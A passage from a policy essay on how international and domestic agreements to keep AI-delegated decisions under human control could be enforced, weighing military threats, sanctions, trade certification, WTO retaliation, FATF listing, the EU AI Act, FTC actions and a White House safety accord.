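Some people who doubt that rivals can penalise each other conclude that rivals shouldn't make such agreements. The late strategist Colin Gray, quoted by Koch and colleagues, made the general case in what he called the arms control paradox. He argued that serious agreements are possible only between states that don't need them, because the rivalry that makes restraint valuable also makes it unattainable. This is the extreme form of the depth argument. Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) continues the tradition with a chapter on the American assumption that states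 will comply with arms control or can be persuaded to.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, apply the argument to China. The paper comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a Washington-area think tank that also published the study by Koch and colleagues. Dodge and Hochberg oppose any AI arms control agreement with Beijing, for roughly these reasons:

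- American courts would make American firms obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own firms did not have to.
- China is behind in advanced models and chips, so a rule that slows everyone down helps it catch up.
- Inspectors cannot tell what a model is for, since the same one can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon.
- Democracies lack the will to punish violations, as they showed when Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles.

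Truthful detection would remove the third reason. The first is the strongest of the rest because it doesn't depend on anyone hiding anything. If only one side's institutions act on a truthful report, the report restrains only that side. But the first reason is a forecast about Beijing's intentions, which Dodge and Hochberg base on its conduct in trade and on the record of other authoritarian states. They can't cite a Chinese record on AI restraint because there has been so little for China to violate.

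In place of an agreement, they want the United States and its allies to withhold the advanced chips, manufacturing tools and expertise that China needs. They cite estimates that this leverage could last five to ten years. According to a note at the end of the paper, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing these estimates. But export controls need enforcement too, and the same section describes serious gaps in them. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. Controls would also do little to limit delegation. They might slow the development of stronger AI in China, but they can't stop a ministry from handing decisions to the AI it already has.

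A more basic objection is that refusing to agree affects what the rival does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that a country may be justified in racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as the best people at every cognitive task) if its rival is certain to race. But they find that certainty implausible, and they argue that a country can influence its rival's choice through cooperation or perhaps careful deterrence. This argument does not help much in a true prisoner's dilemma, so their case also relies on the dangers of the race itself, including war to stop a rival from winning it. These dangers make racing worth less than its supporters suppose.

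On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the sceptics' reasoning to dismiss a pause in AI development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which quotes the remark, urges the two governments to discuss slowing down and replies that such talks require self-interest rather than trust. An AI system out of control could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and Beijing probably worries most about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. These concerns give China a good reason to talk, and perhaps to want American restraint, but they are a weaker reason to expect China to restrain itself.

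Bessent's position was narrower than a refusal to deal with China. Eight days later he was open to discussing "shared risks", according to *Scoop*, an Axios report by Curi and Caputo (2026). On 20 September he announced that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) notes in *Bessent*, an Associated Press report on the proposal, that President Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development because that would help China catch up.

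These positions are compatible because the agreements differ in depth. A pause would be deep and would tempt both sides to cheat. A warning system would be shallow. Downs gives notification procedures for nuclear accidents as a typical example of an agreement that neither side gains by breaking, though a government might still prefer not to report an embarrassing AI incident. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent announced in November is harder to classify, because its depth depends on whether it covers every military decision or only major actions.

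### Threatening force

Others accept that ordinary penalties may fail and conclude that an agreement needs a stronger one. Koch and colleagues lend this view some support by suggesting that the threat of military action may have been the most effective inducement to comply in three of the four historical cases they studied. But they add that the one invasion that followed, in Iraq, brought enormous losses.

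One draft treaty to prevent superintelligence would authorise force in advance. If credible evidence showed that a state was building, or about to build, a superintelligence, other members could act to stop it, including by military means. Force would be a last resort, after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council if there was time. The acting state would have to explain publicly what it was doing and when it would stop, and the treaty's executive council would review the action afterwards.

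The best reason for such a clause is that a superintelligence out of control would threaten everyone, so no fine could make up for the harm. The draft also tries to address Iklé's double sacrifice by having members agree not to treat a measured protective action as aggression and not to retaliate. If they kept that promise, punishing a violator would require much less sacrifice and the threat would be easier to believe. But a state that had just broken the treaty's central promise would have to keep this one while foreign forces acted on its territory.

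Deterrence by force might also arise without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which major powers hold back from destabilising AI projects because they expect rivals to sabotage them. They compare it to the Cold War nuclear standoff and insist that they are analysing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. They argue that the threat of sabotage, if states manage it carefully, could discourage dangerous projects without leading to war.

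Sabotage has an advantage over Iklé's punitive response because it takes away what the cheat was trying to gain, so it can deter even a government that would willingly accept sanctions. It also needs no court or Security Council vote. The main objection is that it could escalate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers both that states might police themselves because they fear sabotage and that they might carry it out and move step by step towards more destructive attacks. Truthful detection would prevent attacks based on false reports, but it would not settle what counts as a provocation or stop the target from retaliating.

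Both proposals concern the development of superintelligence and apply poorly to delegation. A large AI project is a single, conspicuous target that a rival might hope to stop. Delegation usually advances through small changes, such as one more unit whose officers approve every recommendation in two seconds. Accurate detection would reveal each change early, when it is far too minor to justify an attack, so a government that threatened one would probably not be believed. The few cases serious enough to make the threat believable would involve attacking air defences or nuclear command systems, which could easily start the war that human control was supposed to prevent.

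## The view that sanctions and market access can supply the penalty

Trade can be used to punish a violator without attacking it or delegating to AI in return. A state that automates its air defences could lose export markets, bank lending or advanced chips, and a firm that lets software make its decisions could lose customers. A large enough loss is what Iklé called a punitive response.

A violator can lose trade through sanctions or through conditional market access. Sanctions require a government to see the violation, decide to act, persuade its allies, and keep the measures in place while its own exporters complain. Under conditional access, a country admits goods only from places that hold a valid certificate, and its customs officers turn away the rest, so no minister has to make a politically difficult decision to punish the violator when the breach occurs.

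In the original game, even certain detection deterred cheating only if at least 32% of violations drew a response. A government that relies on sanctions has to reach that rate through a series of separate, unpopular decisions. Under conditional access, the response rate is close to 100% once the certificate lapses, unless somebody obtains an exemption. But someone still has to withdraw the certificate, and a violator will focus its lobbying on that decision.

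### How often sanctions work

The standard count of how often sanctions succeed comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott. It scores each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. An episode counts as a success if the two scores multiply to at least 9. On that test, sanctions succeeded in 40 of 115 episodes between 1914 and 1990, or about a third. A later edition with more cases found a similar overall rate, but senders succeeded about half the time when they wanted a modest change of policy and about a fifth of the time when they wanted to stop a military adventure.

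In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape reviewed the 40 reported successes and accepted only five. He judged that force or the threat of it had settled 18. In eight he found no evidence that the target had conceded, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to call. Elliott replied that Pape credited sanctions only where they had worked almost alone, although governments usually combine them with other pressure. For a restraint agreement, Pape's stricter count is probably the better guide if trade measures are meant to replace military threats, and the looser count is probably better if they only have to add to those threats.

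Later researchers objected that these counts concentrate on sanctions that governments actually imposed. A target that is going to give way usually does so when threatened, so imposed sanctions fall mostly on stubborn governments. Daniel Drezner made this case in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), and Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi later assembled more than 1,400 episodes, including threats that nobody carried out. Deterrence is even harder to count, because a government that keeps its promise for fear of sanctions leaves no episode to record. A success rate of a third, or of 4%, is therefore weak evidence of how many violations the prospect of sanctions prevents. It is better evidence that sanctions are unlikely to change a government's mind once it has broken its promise knowing it would be caught.

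### Retaliation through the World Trade Organization

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed in advance how much they may punish one another. A government that thinks another has broken a trade rule brings a complaint to a panel. If the panel agrees, the losing side gets a reasonable period to change its policy. If the loser doesn't change it in time, the complainant can ask to raise its own tariffs against the loser, and arbitrators set the amount, which must be equivalent to the harm the complainant suffers. The loser regains its market access by changing the policy.

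In the original game, retaliation equal to the harm done would be enough to deter cheating, because a state gains 0.7 by cheating and its honest rival loses 1.9. Retaliation of this size fails to deter when the violator gains more than the complainant loses. Suppose a country's firms save $5 billion a year by delegating decisions to AI, while foreign competitors lose $2 billion. That country can accept $2 billion of retaliation every year and still be $3 billion ahead.

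The delay is a worse problem. WTO retaliation does not recover what the violator gained before the ruling. If the payoffs in the game were annual and a case took three years, a state could gain 0.7 three times, put its officers back in charge just before the tariffs took effect, and face no penalty. Some cases take much longer. The United States complained about European subsidies to Airbus in 2004, and in 2019 it won permission to retaliate against $7.5 billion of trade a year. That December the WTO's Appellate Body no longer had enough members to hear new cases, so a losing government could stall a ruling by appealing.

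Accurate detection would shorten such a case by settling the facts, but WTO panels only judge whether members have complied with WTO agreements, and none of these requires members to keep decisions in human hands. The parties would need to add that requirement to a trade agreement or create a similar dispute procedure of their own.

### Leaving the punishment to banks

The Financial Action Task Force sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 65 staff in Paris, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, and most of the people who apply its standards work for private financial institutions. Teams of experts review each country roughly every ten years. The Task Force then decides which countries to put on its public lists, which it updates three times a year.

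A country on the "grey list" has serious weaknesses but has committed itself to fixing them, and it leaves the list once it has done so. The listing doesn't forbid any transaction. Banks and investors decide for themselves whether the country is still worth the risk and the paperwork. (The "black list" is harsher. There the Task Force calls on governments to require extra checks or countermeasures, and in February 2021 it held only Iran and North Korea.)

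Blacklisting countries to combat terrorist financing looks like a working example of what a restraint agreement needs, a public finding followed by a penalty that no government has to order. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls this process market enforcement. She found that international banks moved money away from listed countries, reducing bank inflows by an estimated 15% or so. Listing also significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing.

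But estimates of the penalty vary widely. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), estimates that grey-listing cuts capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 10.5%. The study covers 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. It measures quarterly flows against quarterly GDP, so for an economy that produces $100 billion a year, the central estimate is about $1.9 billion a quarter. Their method selected its control variables from 2,842 candidates, but only about 0.7% of the observations were of countries being grey-listed.

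In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found a much smaller fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the same economy. They were trying to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the evaluation, which would make their figure lower than the full cost. They also found that countries recover only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have closed. Slow recovery makes the threat of listing more frightening, but it also leaves a country already on the list with less to gain from reform.

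Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubt that listing a country brings any general penalty. Missing data had reduced Morse's main analysis to ten listed countries and 656 quarterly observations. When they dropped the control variables that caused the gaps and used 2,680 observations, the estimated fall in bank flows shrank to 2% or 3% and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no consistent harm to investment or development aid. They attribute this to the fact that banks already deal with many conflicting lists and buy risk profiles of individual clients that are far more informative than a warning about a whole country.

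Yet governments behave as if the penalty were real. They hire consultants before their reviews and pass laws to get off the list, and one official compared the prospect of listing to "a gun to the head". A threat can deter without doing much damage if its targets believe in it. That is an uncomfortable basis for a promise about weapons or national power, because a government would then have strong reasons to check whether the penalty is real.

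On balance, a listing probably does cost a country something, but probably less than the early estimates suggested. Applying this result to delegation needs more caution. Lagarda and Verastegui found the losses concentrated in emerging economies and those most open to trade and foreign capital, and Kida and Paetzold left China out of their sample because its size made it unusual. Banks also have their own reason to avoid a country with weak controls, since they may be fined for handling dirty money. They would have no such reason to avoid a country whose ministries let software decide unless a regulator gave them one.

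### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries that had adopted them in law and could enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. A country that lost its certificate would regain its trade by bringing its regulation up to standard.

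Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other governments meet international safety standards, and can bar the airlines of those that don't. It examines the government's ability to supervise its airlines rather than each airline separately.

Trager and colleagues would also let countries make enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification, so a country that kept buying from a violator would risk its own certificate. Punishing a violator normally suffers from free-riding, because each government would rather let another bear the cost. Under this scheme, the bans stay in force until enough governments agree to change the rules, so those that want to spare the violator have to organise. This is a real improvement on sanctions, but it depends on a few large markets, and if one of them left, others might follow.

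A review of international treaties that they cite found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This fits Downs's correlation between depth and enforcement, but neither finding establishes cause and effect.

The proposal would need substantial rewriting to cover delegation. Its sample standards require licences for data centres with more than about a thousand advanced chips and for companies that train very large models, whereas a rule on delegation would have to specify which decisions people must make and how much attention they must give them. The proposal also excludes AI that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services, on the grounds that military agreements will be slower and harder to reach. It would therefore not cover the air-defence networks.

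Trade law leaves some room for penalties of this kind. Trager and colleagues note that the main WTO agreements let governments restrict trade to protect life and health, provided the restriction isn't arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism, and that they contain separate exceptions for security. A ban on products from countries without human oversight would have to fit one of these exceptions, which is easier to argue for medical devices than for shirts from a factory that delegates its purchasing to AI.

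### Linking trade to a promise in the laboratory

Even if trade penalties are legal, governments must decide whether to make trade conditional on another promise. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested when this helps. A public good benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it, and their main example was limiting climate change. Restraint in delegation has the same structure if every state is safer when the others hold back.

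They recruited 600 students at two German universities and put them in groups of five. In each of 25 rounds, every player handed in either a red card to contribute to the public good or a black card to contribute nothing. The instructions never mentioned trade or the climate. In the ordinary game, each player received the full gains from trade whichever card they chose, and a black card always paid three tokens more than a red one. In the linked game, players with red cards and players with black cards lost their trade with each other, as if both sides had imposed tariffs.

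Linking makes cooperation the better choice only if enough others cooperate. In the linked game with high gains from trade, a player earned 22 tokens by playing a red card (cooperating) and 13 by playing a black one if all four others played red. If none of them did, red earned 2 and black 17. Red was the better choice when at least three of the other four played it, or all four if the gains from trade were low.

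The groups also used different voting rules for linking. Under the unilateral rule, one vote forced the whole group into the linked game. Under the multilateral rule, linking needed three votes out of five when trade gains were high and four when they were low, and those who voted for it then had to play red for the next five rounds. The table shows the last five rounds of the experiment, with payoffs in tokens per round.

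| Trade gains and voting rule | Groups that linked | Red cards in linked groups | Payoff in linked groups | Payoff in unlinked groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, unilateral | 80% | 94% | 21.7 | 17.9 |
| High, multilateral | 95% | 99% | 21.6 | 18.8 |
| Low, unilateral | 75% | 72% | 12.4 | 9.9 |
| Low, multilateral | 75% | 100% | 14.0 | 10.2 |

Linking clearly helped when the players had a lot of trade to lose, or when those who wanted it bound themselves first. It did badly when trade gains were low and one player could impose linking on the rest. All twenty groups in that condition tried linking straight away, and their average payoff fell from 11.3 tokens in the earlier unlinked rounds to 10.8. Cooperation broke down about half the time, and groups in both unilateral conditions seldom recovered from a breakdown. Many groups hesitated to use the multilateral rule, but it rarely went wrong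 once they did. Barrett and Dannenberg also tested a non-binding majority vote, which worked no better than letting one player decide.

Every player saw all the cards after every round, so the students could already tell accurately what everyone had played. In the opening rounds, which had no link to trade, they played red only 40% to 46% of the time. Seeing past cards wasn't enough for the unilateral groups either, because players needed to know what the others would do next.

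The players were students playing for a few euros, all five were identical, and the rules guaranteed that trade would continue in the unlinked game. Real governments differ greatly in size, and a failed attempt at linking could damage trade that was going well. Still, the result is evidence against one government announcing tariffs on countries that delegate too much and hoping that others will follow. A better approach would be to sign an agreement that takes effect only when enough trading partners have joined. The theory behind the experiment also assumes that the targets retaliate, which they would have good reason to do, although some proposals for "climate clubs" that tax imports from non-members have assumed that they won't.

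### How much revenue has to be at stake

A firm can calculate whether it would gain more from cheating than it would lose in trade. Suppose a company has revenue of $1 billion and makes a profit of 10%, or $100 million. Letting AI take over decisions that its staff make now would save another 5% of revenue. A share s of its sales comes from markets open only to companies that keep people in charge of those decisions.

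If the company keeps its staff, it earns its profit margin, m, on everything it sells. If it delegates, it loses the share s but earns m plus the saving, a, on the rest. Keeping people in charge pays at least as well when

m ≥ (1 − s)(m + a), that is, when s ≥ a / (m + a).

With a margin of 10% and a saving of 5%, the threshold is one third. The table gives the threshold for other values, all invented for illustration.

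| Saving from delegation, as a share of revenue | Threshold with a 10% margin | Threshold with a 3% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 40% |
| 5% | 33% | 63% |
| 10% | 50% | 77% |
| 20% | 67% | 87% |

Companies with thin margins are the hardest to deter by restricting market access, because they lose little profit when they lose a customer. The loss needed to deter a company also rises as AI improves, so the threat of losing a market that deters a company today may no longer be enough in five years.

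The formula assumes that costs fall in proportion to sales and that exclusion is certain. A company with large fixed costs might lose 40 cents of profit for every dollar of sales it lost, and it would then be worth giving up a saving of 5% to keep access to compliant markets that made up only 11% of revenue. If regulators excluded only half of the companies they caught, the original threshold would double to 67%. If they excluded fewer than a third, the company would delegate even if all its customers were in compliant markets.

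A company could also avoid the choice by running two operations, one with human reviewers for the markets that require them and one without for everyone else. It would lose no sales and still keep part of the saving. That may be acceptable if the aim is to protect customers in the compliant markets, but it defeats an agreement meant to limit delegation everywhere. This is a good reason to certify whole countries, as Trager and colleagues suggest, even though doing so punishes careful companies along with careless ones.

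### What trade penalties reach poorly

A customs officer can test a toy for lead, but nothing in the toy shows whether a person or an AI system chose the supplier, set the price or dismissed the night shift. The usual solution is to audit the whole chain of production, as certifiers of sustainable timber do. Truthful AI systems would make this much easier than it is for timber, because each could report its own part in the decisions. The importing country would still have to decide which decisions count. If one delegated decision anywhere in the chain were enough to exclude a car, hardly any car would qualify, because each contains parts from hundreds of companies. If only the final manufacturer's decisions counted, the manufacturer could have a supplier take over the decisions it wanted to delegate to AI.

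Many of the decisions that people most want to keep in human hands are made by bodies that export nothing, such as courts, welfare offices and air-defence commands. To penalise a country for delegating these decisions to AI, other countries would have to restrict unrelated trade, which is the kind of linking that Barrett and Dannenberg tested. The penalty would then fall on exporters who had no part in the decision to delegate and might have little influence over the ministry that made it.

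The effect of sanctions also depends on what is withheld. A supplier country can't take back chips it has already delivered, so a state can stockpile them before it breaks the agreement. Access to customers, bank credit and rented computing power is easier to cut off, because the violator needs it continually.

Trade penalties also cost the countries that impose them. In 2000 the WTO allowed Ecuador to impose about $200 million a year in retaliation against the European Union over bananas, but Ecuador never did, because more expensive European imports would have hurt its own economy. In the revenue example, customers in the compliant markets may pay up to 5% more than they need to every year, even if nobody cheats. A government facing an election over the cost of living will be tempted to eliminate that extra expense.

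Sanctions against a large economy quickly become expensive for the country that imposes them. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. China raised its own to 125% and restricted exports of several rare earths that American manufacturers depend on. Within about five weeks the two governments had agreed to cut most of these tariffs, even though the dispute was about trade itself and both had expected to gain from holding out. A government that imposed similar tariffs because its rival's officers had started approving interceptions in two seconds would face the same retaliation, and would have to convince its manufacturers that the violation justified a shortage of rare-earth magnets.

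## The view that domestic law can carry an agreement

Each state writes the restraint into its own statutes, and its regulators and courts punish firms that hand over to AI decisions people are supposed to make. Domestic law can therefore punish the people who broke the agreement, whereas a tariff falls on exporters who may have had no say in the violation. No country has to retaliate against another, so none has to choose between punishing a violation and importing goods it needs, such as magnets.

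Suppose two countries agree that a person must make the final decision on every business loan. Each passes a law requiring this and lets its bank regulator fine violators. A bank secretly lets software decide, its AI system truthfully reports this, the regulator brings a case, and a court upholds the fine. Every step after the report depends on the bank's own government. The temptation to cheat therefore shifts from banks to governments, which may prefer to do nothing because their banks will have higher costs than their competitors if the other country doesn't enforce its law.

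### Bribery abroad as a precedent

In 1977 the United States made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. For the next twenty years the companies complained that they lost contracts to foreign competitors, who could often pay bribes legally and in some countries, including Germany, deduct them from tax. In 1997 governments responded by negotiating the Anti-Bribery Convention at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Each country that joins the convention promises to prosecute its own firms and citizens for bribing officials abroad. Limiting delegation to AI creates a similar problem, since a firm has to give up something profitable while fearing that less scrupulous rivals won't.

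The negotiators foresaw that governments would be lenient with their own firms. Article 5 of the convention forbids investigators and prosecutors to consider national economic interest, relations with another state, or who the suspect is. But no court can fine a government that ignores this article. The convention relies instead on peer review, in which officials from two member countries examine a third. They first check whether its law is adequate and, in later rounds, whether its prosecutors use it. The full group of members then publishes a report, which the country under review can comment on but not block.

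Peer review seems to have reduced bribery by some firms. In *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, Jensen and Malesky (2018) surveyed foreign companies in Vietnam. They showed managers a list of business practices and asked only how many their company had used. Some managers, chosen at random, saw a longer list that included paying a bribe. The difference between the two groups' average counts gave an estimate of how common bribery was, without any manager having to admit to it. After the reviews began to concentrate on enforcement in 2010, bribery fell among companies from member countries relative to companies from elsewhere. The reviews carried no penalty of their own, but they made prosecution at home more likely, so exposure alone may not explain the drop.

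Prosecution has remained very uneven. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International rated 47 large exporters, most of them members of the convention, and found active enforcement in only two, the United States and Switzerland.

Lack of evidence is only part of the reason domestic laws go unenforced. In 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office was investigating whether BAE Systems, the country's largest arms maker, had bribed Saudi officials to win orders for military aircraft. Saudi Arabia threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism, and the Office dropped the case that December, when it was close to obtaining Swiss bank records. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 2008 that the decision was lawful. Better evidence would not have saved the case, because the government feared the consequences of continuing the investigation.

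But other members of the convention repeatedly criticised Britain, and Parliament passed a much stricter law, the Bribery Act, in 2010. That year BAE pleaded guilty in an American court to making false statements about its anti-corruption controls, among other things, and paid a $400 million fine.

American cases against foreign firms appear to have pushed other governments to act. Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, found that a country was about twenty times more likely to enforce its own ban on foreign bribery once the United States had applied American law to one of its firms or citizens. They tried to adjust for the fact that American prosecutors don't choose their targets at random. But few countries were enforcing the ban at all, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A plausible explanation is that leniency at home no longer protects a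 firm that will be fined abroad, so its own government has less reason to hold back and can collect a fine itself by bringing the case. American prosecutors could reach many of these firms because they sold shares or did business in the United States, so this is partly another use of market access.

The system therefore relied heavily on one enforcer, the United States. On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause new foreign bribery cases for 180 days while it reviewed its policy, on the grounds that enforcement was putting American companies at a disadvantage. The same complaint had led to the convention. Congress did not repeal the law, and the United States did not leave the convention. In June the department issued new guidelines that favour, among others, cases in which identifiable American companies lost business to bribery. A prosecutor could follow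 that guideline largely by pursuing those companies' foreign competitors.

Other enforcers filled part of the gap. Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint anti-corruption task force in March 2025, and California's attorney general reminded companies in April that bribing foreign officials could also violate state law. Prosecutors generally have at least five years to bring a federal case, so a later administration could still charge bribes paid during the pause. A fine that might come years later would deter delegation less if a firm that delegates early can gain a lead that the fine wouldn't erase.

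### The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone further than most governments in writing human oversight into law. Its AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants, score borrowers, assess welfare claims or help judges apply the law. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it.

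Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

These duties are weaker than those a restraint agreement would impose. A company may let a high-risk system make a decision as long as somebody can effectively supervise it and step in. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to the air-defence networks.

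A company that breaches the oversight duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). Even the maximum fine may be less than the company saves by breaching them. The company in the previous section had revenue of $1 billion and could save 5% of revenue by delegating. If it could make the same saving by leaving out the oversight that the Act requires, it would save $50 million a year and face a fine of at most $30 million. Even if a regulator were certain to detect the breach and imposed the maximum fine every year, the company would be $20 million a year better off. If the case took three years and ended in a single maximum fine, it would be $120 million better off.

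Regulators can also order a company to withdraw a system that breaks the rules. This is probably a greater threat than a fine, because the company can no longer save money by using the system. Public bodies may have less to fear from the Act, since each member state decides how far regulators may fine its own authorities. A welfare office that ignores the oversight duties could face a large fine in one country and none in another.

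None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses such as hiring and lending, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The EU delayed the duties for practical reasons, such as unfinished technical standards, but also to ease the burden on European firms. Any government that prosecutes its own companies will face the same pressure.

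### Enforcing what companies promise

The United States has no general law that requires human oversight of AI, but a company that promises oversight can face legal action for not providing it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If an online lender advertised that a person reviewed every application while software made the decisions, the FTC could bring a case without a statute on AI. An accurate report from the software showing that it made the decisions would be strong evidence.

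A first case generally ends in an order to stop the deception, often without a fine. A company that then violates the order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation. In 2012 Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating it. A penalty that large would matter to any company, but it came seven years after the order.

The more reliably the FTC punishes broken promises about human oversight, the more reason a company's lawyers have to keep such promises vague or leave them out. The FTC can hold a company to a restraint it has chosen to announce, but it would need a legal basis other than deception to impose one on a competitor that stayed silent. It also has no authority over most banks, and it does not police government departments.

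The agency is now using its powers on the largest AI companies. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over the safety of their products (Walker, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for marketing materials and privacy policies as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards (Curi, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*). Investigators can use these to compare what the companies told the public with what they did. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

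The inquiry concerns safety incidents and harm to consumers, so it is only indirect evidence about promises to limit delegation. The agency is also not an obvious supporter of stricter rules. Walker notes that its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI firms of trying to scare Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors from catching up. On the day the subpoenas went out, a group of state attorneys general also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

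### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety at the White House the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the four layers of control that the one-page text calls for. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should assess these controls, and a committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

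The accord does not limit delegation, but it resembles a restraint agreement because rivals promised to take precautions that might slow them down. It states no consequence for breaking the promise. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Axios' *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up part of the accord's message as telling the companies to police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors but left out the FTC. The accord is also fairly shallow. Walker describes its rules as similar to what the companies were already doing.

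Critics have suggested several ways to give the accord force. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomes the outside auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). This small change to the text would have a large effect, because even an accurate report of a violation reaches nobody who can punish it if it goes only to the company responsible. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly argues that self-regulation will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

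Others would rely on the courts. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, calls for "robust legal liability" and regulation, along with changes to the race between developers. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, thinks existing laws already punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

That objection is even stronger for delegation, because much delegation harms nobody in particular. If a lender dismisses its human reviewers and the software makes equally good decisions, no borrower has lost anything and nobody has a reason to sue. The harm that Kulveit and colleagues worry about comes from the combined effect of thousands of such changes. A law meant to prevent it would have to penalise breaking the promise, even when nobody can show an injury.

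The accord might still have some unintended legal effect. A company that advertises outside audits but doesn't carry them out might face a deception case, although the FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to consumers. The accord also mentions that laws or regulations might eventually codify its measures.

### Parallel laws without a treaty

Governments could also restrain their own firms without promising each other anything. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, but that each government can reduce the risks of AI because it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other does. The two would meanwhile exchange information on threats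 and testing methods, and treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

This approach avoids some of the usual problems of enforcement, because a government that regulates for its own reasons doesn't need the threat of a penalty to continue. Sheehan argues that safety measures adopted as a half-hearted concession to another country wouldn't work, so he opposes trading them for looser American export controls on chips. China's record suggests that strict domestic rules are practical. Over four years, China has built a system of mandatory registration and testing for AI models, and Sheehan says this has not dramatically slowed innovation.

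That record also weakens the claim by Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose AI arms control, that Beijing would exempt its own firms from any rules. Beijing regulates them heavily when it wants to. But Sheehan explains that the early rules protected the government's control of online information, so they are poor evidence of what Beijing would enforce for Washington's benefit.

Whether parallel measures can limit delegation depends on the kind of rivalry. In the original air-defence game they fail, because delegating is in each state's interest whatever its rival does. In the assurance game they could succeed if each state were confident enough that the other would hold back. The exchanges that Sheehan recommends could provide that confidence, because governments without information about each other's safeguards tend to assume the worst. Sheehan accepts that the approach might not be enough, depending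 on how the technology develops.

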